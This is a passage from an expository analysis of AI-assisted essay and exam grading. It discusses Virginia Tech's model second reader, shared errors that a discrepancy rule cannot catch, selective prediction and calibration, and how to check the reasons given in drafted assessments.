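An institution also has to decide what the additional reader sees. If they see both earlier scores, they may just pick a number in between. If they see neither, their score is independent, but the institution needs a rule for combining the three. It could have the additional reader score the work before seeing the earlier scores, then look at them and settle the result. Williamson adds that the institution could send the original marker for further training after a large discrepancy, since the marker may have made the mistake.

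### Virginia Tech's second reader

Virginia Tech asks applicants for four short answers of up to 120 words each. Until 2025, two trained people scored each answer on a 12-point scale, and a third person read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that a model would replace one of the two people. A second person now reads the answer if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points.

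The model learned from answers and scores in past admissions cycles. A research team led by Louis Hickman of the psychology department developed and tested it over three years. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment management, said the researchers had shown that their system was "as effective as a real person", according to College Admissions News' *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*, which reposted part of a Forbes interview. He didn't explain how they had measured effectiveness.

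Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) describe the model as designed to "confirm, not replace" the human reader's score. A spokesman went further and told WSLS (2025), a local television station, that grading and scoring are "by people and people alone". That description is fair if the person's score always stands when the model's is close, but wrong if the university averages the two. The announcement and FAQs don't specify which method the university uses, or how it settles a score after the second person has read the essay.

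It's also not entirely clear whether the human reader can see the model's score. The Bulgarian news report *AI чете есета, подпомага за подбора на студенти в САЩ* (Dnes.bg) says the person and the AI score each essay at the same time, which suggests parallel marking. Admissions staff make the final decision, and Espinoza says that grades, the difficulty of an applicant's courses and the choice of major matter most.

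According to Gecker, Espinoza expected to save "at least 8,000 hours", based on two minutes per reading and the previous year's 57,622 applications. Removing one reading of each answer saves

$$57{,}622 \times 4 \times 2 \text{ minutes} = 460{,}976 \text{ minutes} \approx 7{,}700 \text{ hours}$$

So the claim is about right but slightly too high, apparently because of rounding. Espinoza halved a total of nearly 500,000 readings and close to 16,000 hours, but two readings of every answer come to about 461,000 readings and 15,400 hours.

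The real saving also depends on how often the university needs an additional reader. If the old rule sent a share $p_{old}$ of answers to a third person and the new one sends a share $p_{new}$ to a second, the hours saved are

$$7{,}700 \times (1 + p_{old} - p_{new})$$

With shares of 5% and 15%, for example, Virginia Tech would save about 6,900 hours, but its announcement gives neither share. The calculation also leaves out the years of research and continued monitoring of the model. Espinoza gave the 8,000-hour figure soon after the announcement, and Dnes.bg repeated it in January 2026 as time already saved, so it's probably an estimate that nobody has replaced with a measurement.

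Virginia Tech's second readers were faculty and staff volunteers, typically 200 to 300 a year, so most of the time saved would not have been paid as extra hours. The university mainly gains speed, and one person still reads every answer in full.

### What a discrepancy rule misses

Virginia Tech cut its threshold from four points to two, but the two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because the old one applied to the gap between two readers and the new one applies to the gap between a reader and a model. Suppose each reader's score equals the score the essay deserves plus a random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the model always gives the deserved score. The gap between two readers then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, while the gap between a reader and the model has one of $\sigma$.

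With whole-number scores, the smallest gap that triggered the old rule was five points. In this simplified case, a five-point gap between two readers is about as unusual as a gap of $5/\sqrt{2}$, or 3.5 points, between a reader and the model. The new rule applies from three points, so it's still stricter, but by about half a point rather than two. No real model is this accurate, but one that learns to predict typical human scores will tend to avoid extreme ones, which also makes large gaps less common.

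No threshold, however low, catches an error that reader and model share. Let $T$ be the score an essay deserves, $c$ the error they share, and $e_H$ and $e_M$ the errors that only the human or the model makes. Then

$$H = T + c + e_H \qquad M = T + c + e_M \qquad H - M = e_H - e_M$$

Comparing the model's score with the reader's does not reveal an error they share, however large it is. For example, an applicant writes about caring for her grandfather in plain and slightly awkward English. The answer deserves a 9 under the rubric, but the reader is put off by the language and gives it a 5. The model has learned from many readers with the same habit and gives it a 6. Because the scores are only one point apart, the system treats the 5 as confirmed.

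How often the reader and the model are both wrong depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose, as an invented example, that each makes a serious error on 10% of essays. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1% of essays, or 2,300 of Virginia Tech's roughly 230,000 answers. If the model is instead wrong on half of the essays that the reader gets wrong, the number rises to about 11,500. The overlap can therefore matter more than the accuracy of either marker.

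Two human readers can also share an error. But a few hundred readers have varied habits, so an applicant with one harsh reader might get a lenient second one, whereas the model is the second reader for every applicant. Williamson points out that systems trained on human marks can pick up the markers' biases, which makes shared errors more likely when a university trains a model on its own past scores.

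Parallel marking works better against mistakes that only the model or only the person makes. Williamson cites research in which scoring engines based on a language model gave undeserved credit to essays with shuffled words and to nonsense written in complex language. A human reader would notice both, and the gap between the two scores would bring in another person. Comparing the scores can also reveal a reader's mistakes, such as mixing up two essays or typing 1 instead of 11.

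A small model error that always goes in the same direction is harder to catch. If the model scores one group of students two points too low on each answer, and the readers score them correctly, the gap never exceeds Virginia Tech's threshold. Averaging the two scores would then lower each of these students' results by one point per answer, while using the human score would leave them correct.

Williamson recommends monitoring whether discrepancies between reader and model affect some groups of students more than others. This can reveal errors that the model makes and the reader doesn't, but not errors they share, because those produce no discrepancy. To find shared errors, an institution would need independent markers to re-mark a random sample of the essays on which reader and model agreed.

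### The person scores first and then sees the model's score

In the third order, the reader scores the work and the system saves that score before it shows the model's. The reader can then keep the first score or revise it, and the second entry is final. The same person reconsiders the work when the scores disagree, so the institution doesn't need another reader. It also has a record of both human scores and can see how often readers changed theirs after seeing the model's.

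In *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025) tested this order in a randomised trial with a non-profit in Ghana that hires recent graduates to teach in rural schools for two years. The trial covered 697 applications, each with answers to six essay questions. Evaluators graded each answer from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and applicants with a total of at least 18 could attend an in-person assessment day.

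The researchers randomly assigned the applications to three groups. In the first, only a person's grades counted. In the second, which had 328 applications, a person recorded a grade, saw GPT-4's grade and then entered a final one. In the third, only GPT-4's grades counted. GPT-4 had the organisation's criteria but no graded examples. Different staff ran the assessment day without knowing which group each candidate came from, and candidates who scored at least 50 out of 100 got an offer.

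The table gives the percentage of all applicants in each group who reached each stage, adjusted for the evaluator and a few characteristics of the applicant.

| Group | Passed the essay stage | Attended the assessment | Got an offer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 59.3 | 28.4 | 20.6 | 14.9 |
| Human first, then GPT-4 | 65.3 | 33.4 | 25.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4 only | 88.8 | 46.8 | 38.0 | 25.8 |

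The model-only group did much better than the human-only group. The group in which people saw the model's grade did only slightly better, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the first human grade differed from GPT-4's, evaluators changed their grade only 28.5% of the time, usually by about one point, and their final grade differed from the model's 80.6% of the time. They were much more likely to lower a grade than to raise it, revising 62% of the time when the model's grade was lower and 23% when it was higher.

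So people who have committed to a number don't simply adopt the model's. This helps keep their judgment independent, but it also means that the organisation gained little from the model. Grading took 13% to 17% longer with the model's input. Even the first grade wasn't fully independent of the model, because evaluators knew in advance when they would see a recommendation and spent about 10% less time on the first grade in those cases. A system could avoid this by not telling evaluators in advance which cases will come with a model's score.

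The model-only result is less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4 passed almost 89% of applicants, far more than the human graders did. It screened out few people, and more people at the assessment day meant more offers. A university with 7,000 places can't increase its offers this way. However, about 81% of those who attended from the model-only group got an offer, against about 73% from the human-only group. The extra candidates were apparently not weak, and the human graders may have been turning away people who would have done well.

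Awuah and colleagues also compared only the highest-ranked applicants in each group. Among the top 50, 32% of the human-only group and 49% of the model-only group got an offer. For the top ten, the figures were 33% and 71%. This is better evidence that the model ranked people well, though the top-ten comparison includes only 63 applicants across all three groups, even with ties. The difference between the model-only group and the group graded by humans with AI help wasn't statistically significant in either comparison.

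The trial has other limits as a guide for education. It concerned hiring, and the outcome was one organisation's interview score rather than later classroom performance. Half of the invited candidates didn't attend. The researchers used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, which is now very old, and newer models could be less generous or easier to trust. Most importantly for the choice of order, no group of evaluators saw the model's grade before giving their own, so the trial can't show whether the human-first order leads to better decisions than letting the model draft first.

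### Whether a model should count as a reader

The best argument for counting a model as a reader is that human readers disagree so much. In the Ghanaian trial, two evaluators gave the same answer the same grade only 44% of the time, while GPT-4's repeated grades matched about 80% of the time. Even experienced admissions officers don't always agree on what they want from a personal essay, according to a researcher quoted by CU Boulder. Two human readers may judge the same applicant quite differently, and averaging their judgements doesn't necessarily give a good result.

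Without a model, a university may not have a second careful reader for each application. With more than 57,000 applications, it could use tired readers, send decisions later, or stop asking for essays. A model that checks every human score, and prompts further review when its own score is far from the reader's, seems better than a single reader with no check.

But agreeing with oneself is a low standard, since a model that gives every essay a 7 would meet it perfectly. Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor who studies the ethics of AI, told Dnes.bg's source that AI scoring rewards predictable writing, the opposite of what teachers want from students. If she's right, the model is more likely to give an original essay a low score. That would often lead to another human reading under parallel marking with a threshold, but under averaging the applicant would lose points for originality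 whenever the gap between the two scores was within the allowed limit.

Virginia Tech says that its researchers rigorously tested the model for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement contains no error rates or results for different groups of applicants. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the model is as good as the reader it replaced. Even close agreement with human scores wouldn't show that it is, since people and scoring systems can rely on different features of the text, as Williamson notes.

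Some students object to any AI reader. Katherine Woody, a student at Virginia Tech, told WSLS that applying to a college is very personal and that a human reader adds "that element of understanding". The new system keeps a human reader, so her objection applies more strongly to a system where people read only the model's summary.

A model can also help without judging the applicant. At Caltech, an AI voice interviews some applicants on video about their research projects, and faculty and admissions officers review the recordings, according to the Los Angeles Times. The university used these interviews for roughly 10% of recent early applicants. The choice of questions can still be unfair, but staff see the applicant's own answers and have no AI score to react to.

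Parallel marking is the best of the three orders for scores that count when an institution already pays for two readers. The person should score without seeing the model's result, and the person's score should stand unless another person changes it. The model's result then serves as a check on the reader, and the institution can truthfully say that a person chose every score.

Where only one person marks the work, parallel marking adds cost, and the institution has to justify it by better marking rather than saved time. A teacher who marks alone can reasonably score the work first and then look at the model's result, since this needs no second member of staff. If the institution can't afford a full human reading, changing the order won't help, because the person who confirms the score hasn't assessed the work.

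## Sending only uncertain cases to a person

An institution that can't have people read every answer could have them read only the answers that the model is likely to get wrong. This is the idea behind *selective prediction*. The model gives each answer a score and a confidence. If the confidence is at or above a threshold, the score stands, and people mark the rest. This saves more time than parallel marking, but it leaves some students' answers without a human reader.

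Two numbers describe how such a system performs. *Coverage* is the share of answers that it scores automatically, and *selective risk* is the error rate within that share. If the system receives $n$ answers, scores $a$ of them automatically and gets $w$ of those wrong, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{a}{n} \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{w}{a}$$

If 500 of 1,000 answers pass the threshold and 4% of those get the wrong mark, coverage is 50% and selective risk is 4%. Twenty wrong marks then reach students without a person reviewing them.

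An error rate of 4% per answer also adds up over an exam. If the exam has 20 such questions, a typical student gets ten automatic marks. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten is wrong is $1 - 0.96^{10}$, or about one in three.

A higher threshold lowers the selective risk but leaves more work for people. The numbers in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical of a confidence score that works well.

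| Scored automatically | Selective risk | Wrong marks nobody sees | Read by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15% | 150 | 0 |
| 700 | 7% | 49 | 300 |
| 500 | 4% | 20 | 500 |
| 300 | 2% | 6 | 700 |
| 100 | 1% | 1 | 900 |

The first 300 human readings remove 101 unseen errors, about one for every three readings. Cutting the automatic scores from 500 to 300 takes 200 more readings and removes 14 errors, or one for every 14 readings. The last step removes one error for every 40 readings. People also make mistakes on the answers they read. The uncertain answers probably take longer than average to mark, so 50% coverage saves less than half the work.

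### Calibrating the confidence score

A confidence score is *calibrated* if it matches how often the model is right. For example, the model should correctly mark 80% of the answers it marks with a confidence of 0.8. To measure calibration, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share the model marked correctly, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. This average is the *expected calibration error*.

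For example, a model marks 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 of them (80%) right, a gap of 0.15. It marks another 40 with an average confidence of 0.70 and gets 26 (65%) right, a gap of 0.05. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

*Temperature scaling* is a simple way to reduce this error. The model first gives every possible grade $g$ a raw score $z_g$. The system divides all the raw scores by the same number $T$, the temperature, and turns them into probabilities:

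$$p(g) = \frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_h e^{z_h/T}}$$

The confidence is the probability of the most likely grade. If the raw scores for grades 0, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 4, the model picks grade 2 with a confidence of 94% at a temperature of $T = 1$ and 74% at $T = 2$. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it, but neither changes the grade. To choose $T$, someone tries many values on answers that people have already marked and keeps the one with the smallest calibration error.

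A confidence score is useful for deciding which marks to send to a person only if it is higher for correct marks than for wrong ones. Calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right 75% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct marks from its wrong ones.

Some methods also offer a guarantee. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) describes a way to control the error among the cases left to the model. The guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable, which roughly means that only chance determined which cases people had already marked and which are new. An exam board couldn't rely on last year's marks for this, because last year's exam had different questions. It would first have to mark a random sample of this year's answers.

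### Why a model's confidence can mislead

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and each prediction comes with a probability. Williamson explains that this probability reflects which words are likely to follow much more than whether the resulting statement is true. The probability of the token containing the mark is therefore a limited guide to whether the mark is right. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, add that the decision is already made by the time a model writes the mark, so the probability mostly reflects how predictable that last step was.

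A common alternative is to ask the model how confident it is. Another is to run it several times and count how often it gives the same mark. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with token probabilities on seven open models and three sets of science answers. Asking the model gave the best calibration, with an average error of 0.166, against 0.229 for repeated runs and 0.235 for token probabilities. Cong and colleagues got the lowest calibration error from repeated runs, but they had first corrected each score using human marks, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues used raw scores. Token probabilities had the highest average error in both studies.

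All three methods gave confidence estimates that were too high. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found that 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8, although the models typically got only 70% to 78% of the marks right. In the repeated runs, all five marks agreed 89.5% of the time. A threshold of 0.8 would have let most answers in this study through without human review.

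### How much of the marking models can do alone

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also measured how many answers a model could score while keeping selective risk below a fixed limit. At a 5% limit, the best coverage was 19.5%, on short science answers. On longer chemistry answers, the larger models covered only about 4% on average when the researchers used stated confidence, even at a 10% limit. All seven models tested were open, and newer commercial ones may do better.

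Cong and colleagues got better results by using more information. They grouped similar student answers that people had already marked. If people had given different marks to the answers in a group, the system treated new answers close to that group as doubtful. They combined this measure with the three kinds of model confidence and the length of the answer. When they set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest confidence, accuracy on the rest rose from about 70% to 90%.

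This is a large improvement, but one automatic mark in ten was still wrong. The method also needs people to mark a sample of the same kind of answers, 10% of the data in this study. Cong and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that best balances accuracy and saved effort. That may suit practice quizzes, but for marks that count it seems better to set the highest acceptable error rate first and accept whatever coverage that allows, even if it's only 10%.

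Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, tried another kind of filter at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. GPT-5 marked the open questions in 342 handwritten exams, using the same rubric as the teaching assistants, whose marks the researchers treated as correct. The filter didn't use the model's own confidence. It estimated from a student's other results how likely they were to get each rubric item right, and compared this with GPT-5's mark:

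$$\text{risk} = |\text{GPT-5's mark} - \text{expected mark}|$$

GPT-5's mark and the expected mark both run from 0 to 1. If GPT-5 gives a student 0 on an item where the expected mark is 0.9, the risk is 0.9 and a person checks the item.

| Filter | Accepted automatically | Agreement with assistants (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.85 |
| Loose: risk up to 0.3 | 81% | 0.89 |
| Strict: risk up to 0.2 and at least some credit | about 30% | 0.95 |

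R² measures how closely the two sets of marks follow each other, and 1 is a perfect fit. Kortemeyer and colleagues consider only the strict setting good enough for real use. It sends every item GPT-5 marked wrong to a person, so the automatic marks all give the student credit.

Some students wrote on the wrong page of the exam or attached loose sheets, and GPT-5 could miss that work because it saw only the designated pages. Many students also skipped the open questions because they were worth few points, which made it harder to estimate what each student should be able to do.

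### CHiL(L)Grader

In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) built a system at Stockholm University that combines selective prediction with learning from teachers' corrections. They first trained a small open language model on answers with human grades, then calibrated it with temperature scaling. The system accepts grades when the model's confidence is high and sends the other answers to a teacher. It then trains the model on the teacher's grades, mixed with older examples to preserve its earlier learning, and recalibrates it.

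The researchers tested it on answers from school science, engineering and a master's course in data mining. They report that it scored 35% to 65% of responses automatically with a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.80, which they regard as expert-level. These percentages are partly a design choice, because the researchers picked confidence thresholds to keep the share scored automatically at a practical level, typically within this range.

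The results for the individual datasets are weaker than this summary suggests. In the main test, the system reached a kappa of 0.80 on data mining, at 35% coverage, and on engineering, at 45% coverage. On school science, its best kappa was 0.764, and kappa fell to 0.410 in the next round.

The data-mining result comes from only 46 of 131 answers, those accepted at a confidence threshold of 0.4. Kappa was 0.882 for these answers and 0.535 for those sent to a teacher, so the confidence score did separate more reliable grades from less reliable ones. But about five of the 46 accepted grades were off by more than one point, on questions worth 5, 8 or 10 points.

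It's less clear how much the system learned from the corrections. Kappa for accepted data-mining answers rose from 0.458 to 0.882 after one round. But across all 131 answers, it rose only from 0.705 to 0.719 on questions the model had seen in training and from 0.365 to 0.474 on new ones, so much of the larger improvement probably came from selecting easier answers.

No teachers took part in the experiment. Raikote and colleagues used the grades already in the datasets as corrections, which is reasonable for a first test but avoids a problem that would arise in live use. The system needs correct grades for the answers it has accepted in order to recalibrate. In a real exam nobody would have graded those answers, so staff would have to mark a sample of them. The system also learns only from answers that fell below the threshold. If it grades some type of answer wrongly but with high confidence,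 no teacher sees the mistake and the training doesn't correct it.

Retraining can also damage the model. When the researchers retrained another model without the older examples, kappa fell from 0.863 to 0.025, hardly better than chance. The model was still confident enough to accept almost 40% of the answers. A school that retrains a grading model during the exam season should test every new version on answers with known marks before using it.

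### Students whose answers nobody reads

When an answer is marked automatically, the model is the sole marker, which Ofqual's rules forbid. A person chose the threshold, but that was a decision about procedure, made without seeing any student's work. A university could truthfully say that people mark the difficult answers, but not that a person decides every mark.

Students also get their marks by different methods. One student's answer might go to an examiner who gives credit for an unusual but valid argument, while another's gets a confident low mark from the model. Williamson sees this as a risk to fairness. Two human examiners can also differ, but they have had the same training and can discuss a difficult case.

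The ETH filter shows how this can disadvantage weaker students. One strong student made a sign error early in a problem but did the later steps correctly. A teaching assistant gave credit for those steps, as is common in mathematics, but GPT-5 didn't. The filter flagged the low marks because they were surprising for a strong student. If a weaker student had made the same error, the low marks might have looked normal, and the loose filter would have accepted them. The strict filter avoids this because it sends a person every case where GPT-5 refuses credit.

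Confidence can also be less reliable for some groups than for others. Suppose 440 of the 500 automatic marks in the example belong to native speakers and 60 to students writing in a second language. If 11 of the native speakers' marks and 9 of the second-language students' marks are wrong, the selective risk is 4% overall, but 2.5% for native speakers and 15% for second-language students.

A higher confidence threshold doesn't necessarily help. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found on five image and language datasets that leaving out uncertain cases can raise average accuracy while widening the gaps between groups. Accuracy fell for some groups. This can happen when a model relies on a misleading clue. For example, if it treats awkward grammar as a sign of poor understanding, it may be most confident when it wrongly marks down a second-language writer.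 Raising the threshold then removes the model's correct but less confident marks for these writers and keeps its confident errors.

None of these datasets involved grading, so the size of the effect in an exam is uncertain. An institution can measure it by having people mark a random sample of the accepted answers from each group. This takes a fair amount of work because small samples give imprecise estimates. If people find 4 errors in a sample of 100, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

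### Routing by consequence

An institution can choose which scripts to send to a person by what a mistake would change, rather than by how confident the model is. If the pass mark is 40 out of 100, an error of three points can change whether a script with 41 points passes, but not whether one with 75 does. The institution could therefore have people mark every script that the model scores between 35 and 45. If 120 of 1,000 scripts fall in this range, people mark 12% of them.

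Sending only borderline scripts to a person works best when there is one boundary, such as between remedial and standard mathematics. With a boundary every ten points, every script between two boundaries is within five points of one. The method also doesn't suit scholarships or degrees where every point counts. In England, exam boards set grade boundaries after marking, so they would have to send borderline scripts to people in a second round.

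The range of scores sent to a person also has to be wider than the model's usual error. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) tested six recent versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude on about 28 discrete mathematics exams. Even the best result was off by an average of 8 points on the exam total, so a range of five points on either side of the pass mark would miss many scripts that the model puts on the wrong side of it. They suggest a review queue that ranks cases by the severity of the problem, its effect on the score and the model's confidence, but they didn't test it.

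Another weakness is that the model's own score determines which scripts count as borderline. If a script deserves 62 points and the model gives it 25, the script looks like a clear fail and nobody reads it. To prevent this, the institution would have to send every failing script to a person, as well as those just above the pass mark.

The decision to send a case to a person can also depend on both the AI's confidence and whether its uncertainty could change the outcome. *Beyond the Score* (2025) uses a method that gives each essay a set of possible marks instead of a single one. The set has at least a 90% probability of containing the true mark. If the set is {4, 5} and both marks are a pass, the uncertainty doesn't affect whether the student passes. If it is {3, 4} and only 4 is a pass, a person should read the essay. But the 90% guarantee is an average over all essays, so the sets could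 still miss the true mark more often for one group of students.

Selective prediction seems reasonable for practice quizzes and other formative work, since little depends on the mark. For marks that count, the error rates in these studies are too high to leave even the cases the model is confident about without a person checking them. Admissions essays are even less suitable because they have no correct score, so nobody can measure the selective risk.

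An institution can still use the model to decide which work gets a second reader. One person marks everything, and a second person reads the answers where the model is uncertain or a small error would change the result. This saves less time than sending only uncertain cases to a person, but a person marks every student's work.

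## What a drafted assessment contains and how its reasons can mislead

People who mark every student's work can still use drafted assessments, either after recording their own score or as a starting point, but they need to be able to check the draft against the work. A bare score gives them nothing to check, and adding a paragraph of general praise and criticism helps only a little.

### The parts of a usable draft

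For each criterion in the rubric, a usable draft contains:

- the passage in the student's work that supports the score
- the line of the rubric that applies to it
- any evidence for a higher or lower score
- the proposed score

A drafted assessment should also list missing information and points of uncertainty. Sapkota and Murshed propose a similar template for mathematics exams, with credit for each criterion, evidence from the answer and a flag for doubtful cases. They suggest that instructors also see alternative scores, while students get a shorter version. They didn't test whether instructors work better with this template.

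A model can easily treat missing information as evidence that the student hasn't done something. If GPT-5's results in the ETH Zurich trial had listed the pages it received, a marker would have known where to look for misplaced work. Similarly, an applicant whose file lacks a teacher's letter may still have impressed a teacher.

A percentage is a poor way to express uncertainty. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, asked three models to state their confidence in each mark, found the answers uninformative and left them out of the analysis. A specific doubt, such as "2 or 3, depending on whether the second example counts", is more useful because the marker can resolve it by reading the example.

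The model can score each criterion separately. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues submitted each Estonian trial exam essay to the models nine times, once per criterion, so that the scores wouldn't affect each other. Each time, the model had to explain its reasoning before giving a score. Scoring about 780 essays with GPT-4.1 cost only around $20.

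Separate scores for each criterion may not reflect separate judgements. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) studied 25 small open models as they scored answers from an English test in Taiwan. They found internal patterns that corresponded to criteria such as grammar and vocabulary, then strengthened them. On an answer with deliberately worsened grammar, strengthening the grammar pattern changed the score hardly more than strengthening the vocabulary pattern did. These models weren't trained to follow instructions, so larger commercial models may separate the criteria better. Human markers can also let a general impression influence every score. Still, a reviewer shouldn't treat four similar criterion scores as four independent pieces of evidence.

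### Whether to include an overall recommendation

An overall recommendation saves time when there are many cases, and some reviewers will want one. However, it gives reviewers a single conclusion to agree with before they have looked at the parts. In grading, it's also unnecessary, because software can add up the criterion scores after the marker has confirmed them. In admissions, a recommendation to admit depends on the other applicants and on how much weight the university gives to grades, essays and circumstances, and that weighting is a choice for the people who run admissions.

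Asking for a verdict may also affect the model's own assessment. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, the two summaries were paraphrases of the same content, so the models had no good reason to prefer either. The researchers added labels stating what kind of software had written each summary, first the wrong way round and then correctly. They compared three sets of instructions:

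| Instructions | Verdicts that changed with the labels |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict and a short explanation | 76–85% |
| Consider four criteria, then give a verdict | 76–82% |
| Quote evidence for each criterion, then score using only those notes | 5–22% |

Listing the criteria alone hardly helped. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, models that considered criteria were even more likely to favour it than models that gave a verdict directly. Settling the evidence first worked much better in both tests. The study has no confidence intervals and didn't involve student work, but it supports putting the passage before the score in a draft. It seems best to leave an overall recommendation out of admissions drafts, and a total should appear only after the marker has settled the criterion scores.

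### A poor draft and a good one

Suppose a 15-year-old writes this short essay on whether a town should close a street to cars:

> I think the town should close Mill Street for cars. My uncle has a shop there and he can not hear the customers when lorries pass. In Easter week the street was closed for repairs and he sold more than in a normal week. Some people say that old persons need the car to come. This is true, but the bus stop is only two minutes away. So it is good for the shops and for the people.

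The rubric has two criteria, evidence and objections, each worth up to three points. It doesn't score language. For evidence, a student gets 1 point for general claims, 2 for one relevant, specific example and 3 for two or more. For objections, a student gets 1 point for naming an objection, 2 for a partial reply and 3 for a full reply.

A poor draft might look like this:

> Score: 4 out of 6. Confidence: 92%. The essay takes a clear position and shows good awareness of the local context. It refers to trade statistics but does not develop them, and the argument lacks depth. More sophisticated language would make it more persuasive.

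This sounds like a teacher's comment, but the essay contains no trade statistics, and the rubric doesn't cover sophisticated language. The draft also doesn't show how the four points divide between the criteria, so a teacher who doubts the score has to grade the essay again from the beginning.

A good draft could propose the same number of points:

| Criterion | Passage | Rubric line | Evidence for another score | Score |
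|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | "In Easter week the street was closed for repairs and he sold more than in a normal week." | 2: one relevant, specific example | The noise from lorries may count as a second example, which would give 3 | 2 |
| Objections | "This is true, but the bus stop is only two minutes away." | 2: partial reply | Some readers may accept the bus as a full reply, which would give 3 | 2 |

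Below the table, the draft would include two notes: "This assessment leaves out the second page of the scan, which the software could not read. It is uncertain whether the noise from lorries counts as evidence."

The teacher can now check the second page and decide whether the noise counts. If it does, the student gets 5. The teacher still has to read the whole essay, because the draft contains only the passages the model picked out.

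### Why the reasons may not explain the score

A set of reasons is *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its score. Reasons written after the score can't have caused it, but reasons written first can influence it, since the model generates the score partly from the text it has already written. Even then, any feature of the essay can affect the score without appearing in the reasons, because the essay is also part of the model's input. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), a study of models that assess teaching, cites earlier research in which models gave unfaithful reasons even for correct answers.

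In Corsi and colleagues' study, essays with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models but not from the human markers. A draft could therefore contain praise for an essay's "well-developed argument" when complex sentences had raised the mark. The marker might find a decent argument in the essay, agree with the praise and never learn that the same argument in simpler sentences would have got a lower mark.

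Sometimes the reasons visibly conflict with the score. In the pilot in Washington State that Tian and colleagues describe, an English teacher's students asked why some of their feedback was so positive when the score was low. Reasons that fit a wrong score are more dangerous because they are less likely to prompt such questions. A later section covers how reviewers respond to them.

### Checking the reasons

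Software can check whether each quotation appears in the student's work. An exact search will sometimes fail because the model has changed the spelling, for example from "can not" to "cannot". The system should then show the marker the original passage. If it finds nothing similar, as with the trade statistics, it should reject the draft.

Software can also check that the cited criterion belongs to this question and that the score doesn't exceed the maximum. The marker has to judge whether the passage meets the rubric line. The Easter sentence is a specific example, but a model could just as easily cite "it is good for the shops", which is only a claim.

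A drafted assessment can quote an essay accurately and cite a relevant criterion even if the quoted passage didn't lead to the score. One way to test whether it did is to delete the passage and have the model score the essay again. If the score stays the same, the passage may not have mattered, but the rest of the essay may also be enough to justify the score. Without the Easter sentence, the essay would still give the noise from lorries as an example, so a 2 for evidence would still be correct.

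The opposite test keeps only the cited passage. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a standard measure for this, called *sufficiency*:

$$\text{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^R)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the model's score for its original answer when it has the whole text, and $s(x^R)$ is its score for the same answer when it has only the cited passage. Suppose these scores are probabilities, and the probability of a 2 for evidence is 0.8 with the whole essay and 0.7 with the Easter sentence alone. The difference is only 0.1, so the sentence is nearly sufficient. If the probability fell to 0.3 instead, something else in the essay must have contributed to the original 0.8.

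These tests require extra runs and produce texts that no student would write. They work better as a check on a few hundred drafts before an institution adopts a system than as a routine step for every essay.

### Reruns and irrelevant changes

A simpler check is to score the same work again and see whether the result changes. Corsi and colleagues had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each mark 165 psychology assignments five times. The marks were very stable, with a consistency of 0.968 to 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Even so, the least stable model put about 13% of the assignments in more than one degree class (such as first or upper second) across the five rounds.

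Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, got much less stable results from other models. They had Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-oss-120b each grade the same 180 reports three times. The reports came from a graduate software engineering course in Hong Kong. On a similar measure, Grok's consistency between runs was at least 0.67, while GPT-oss-120b's was poor, generally below 0.5. Both studies used the setting meant to minimise randomness.

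Another useful test is to change something that shouldn't affect the grade, such as what else is in the session. Zhou and colleagues had Grok grade 50 of the reports either separately or one after another, with all the earlier reports and grades still in its context. The grades differed significantly between the two methods. Reversing the file-name order of the reports made no significant difference to the grades overall, but individual reports changed rank.

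The researchers also checked what share of the reports that teaching assistants had graded low were among Grok's lowest 20%. The share was 42% when Grok graded the reports separately, and 33% or 25% when it graded them in sequence. These percentages would fit a group of only 12 weak reports, in which case the largest gap is two reports. So the evidence that grading in sequence makes grades less accurate is weak, although there is good evidence that it changes them. Starting a new session for every student avoids the problem and takes little effort.

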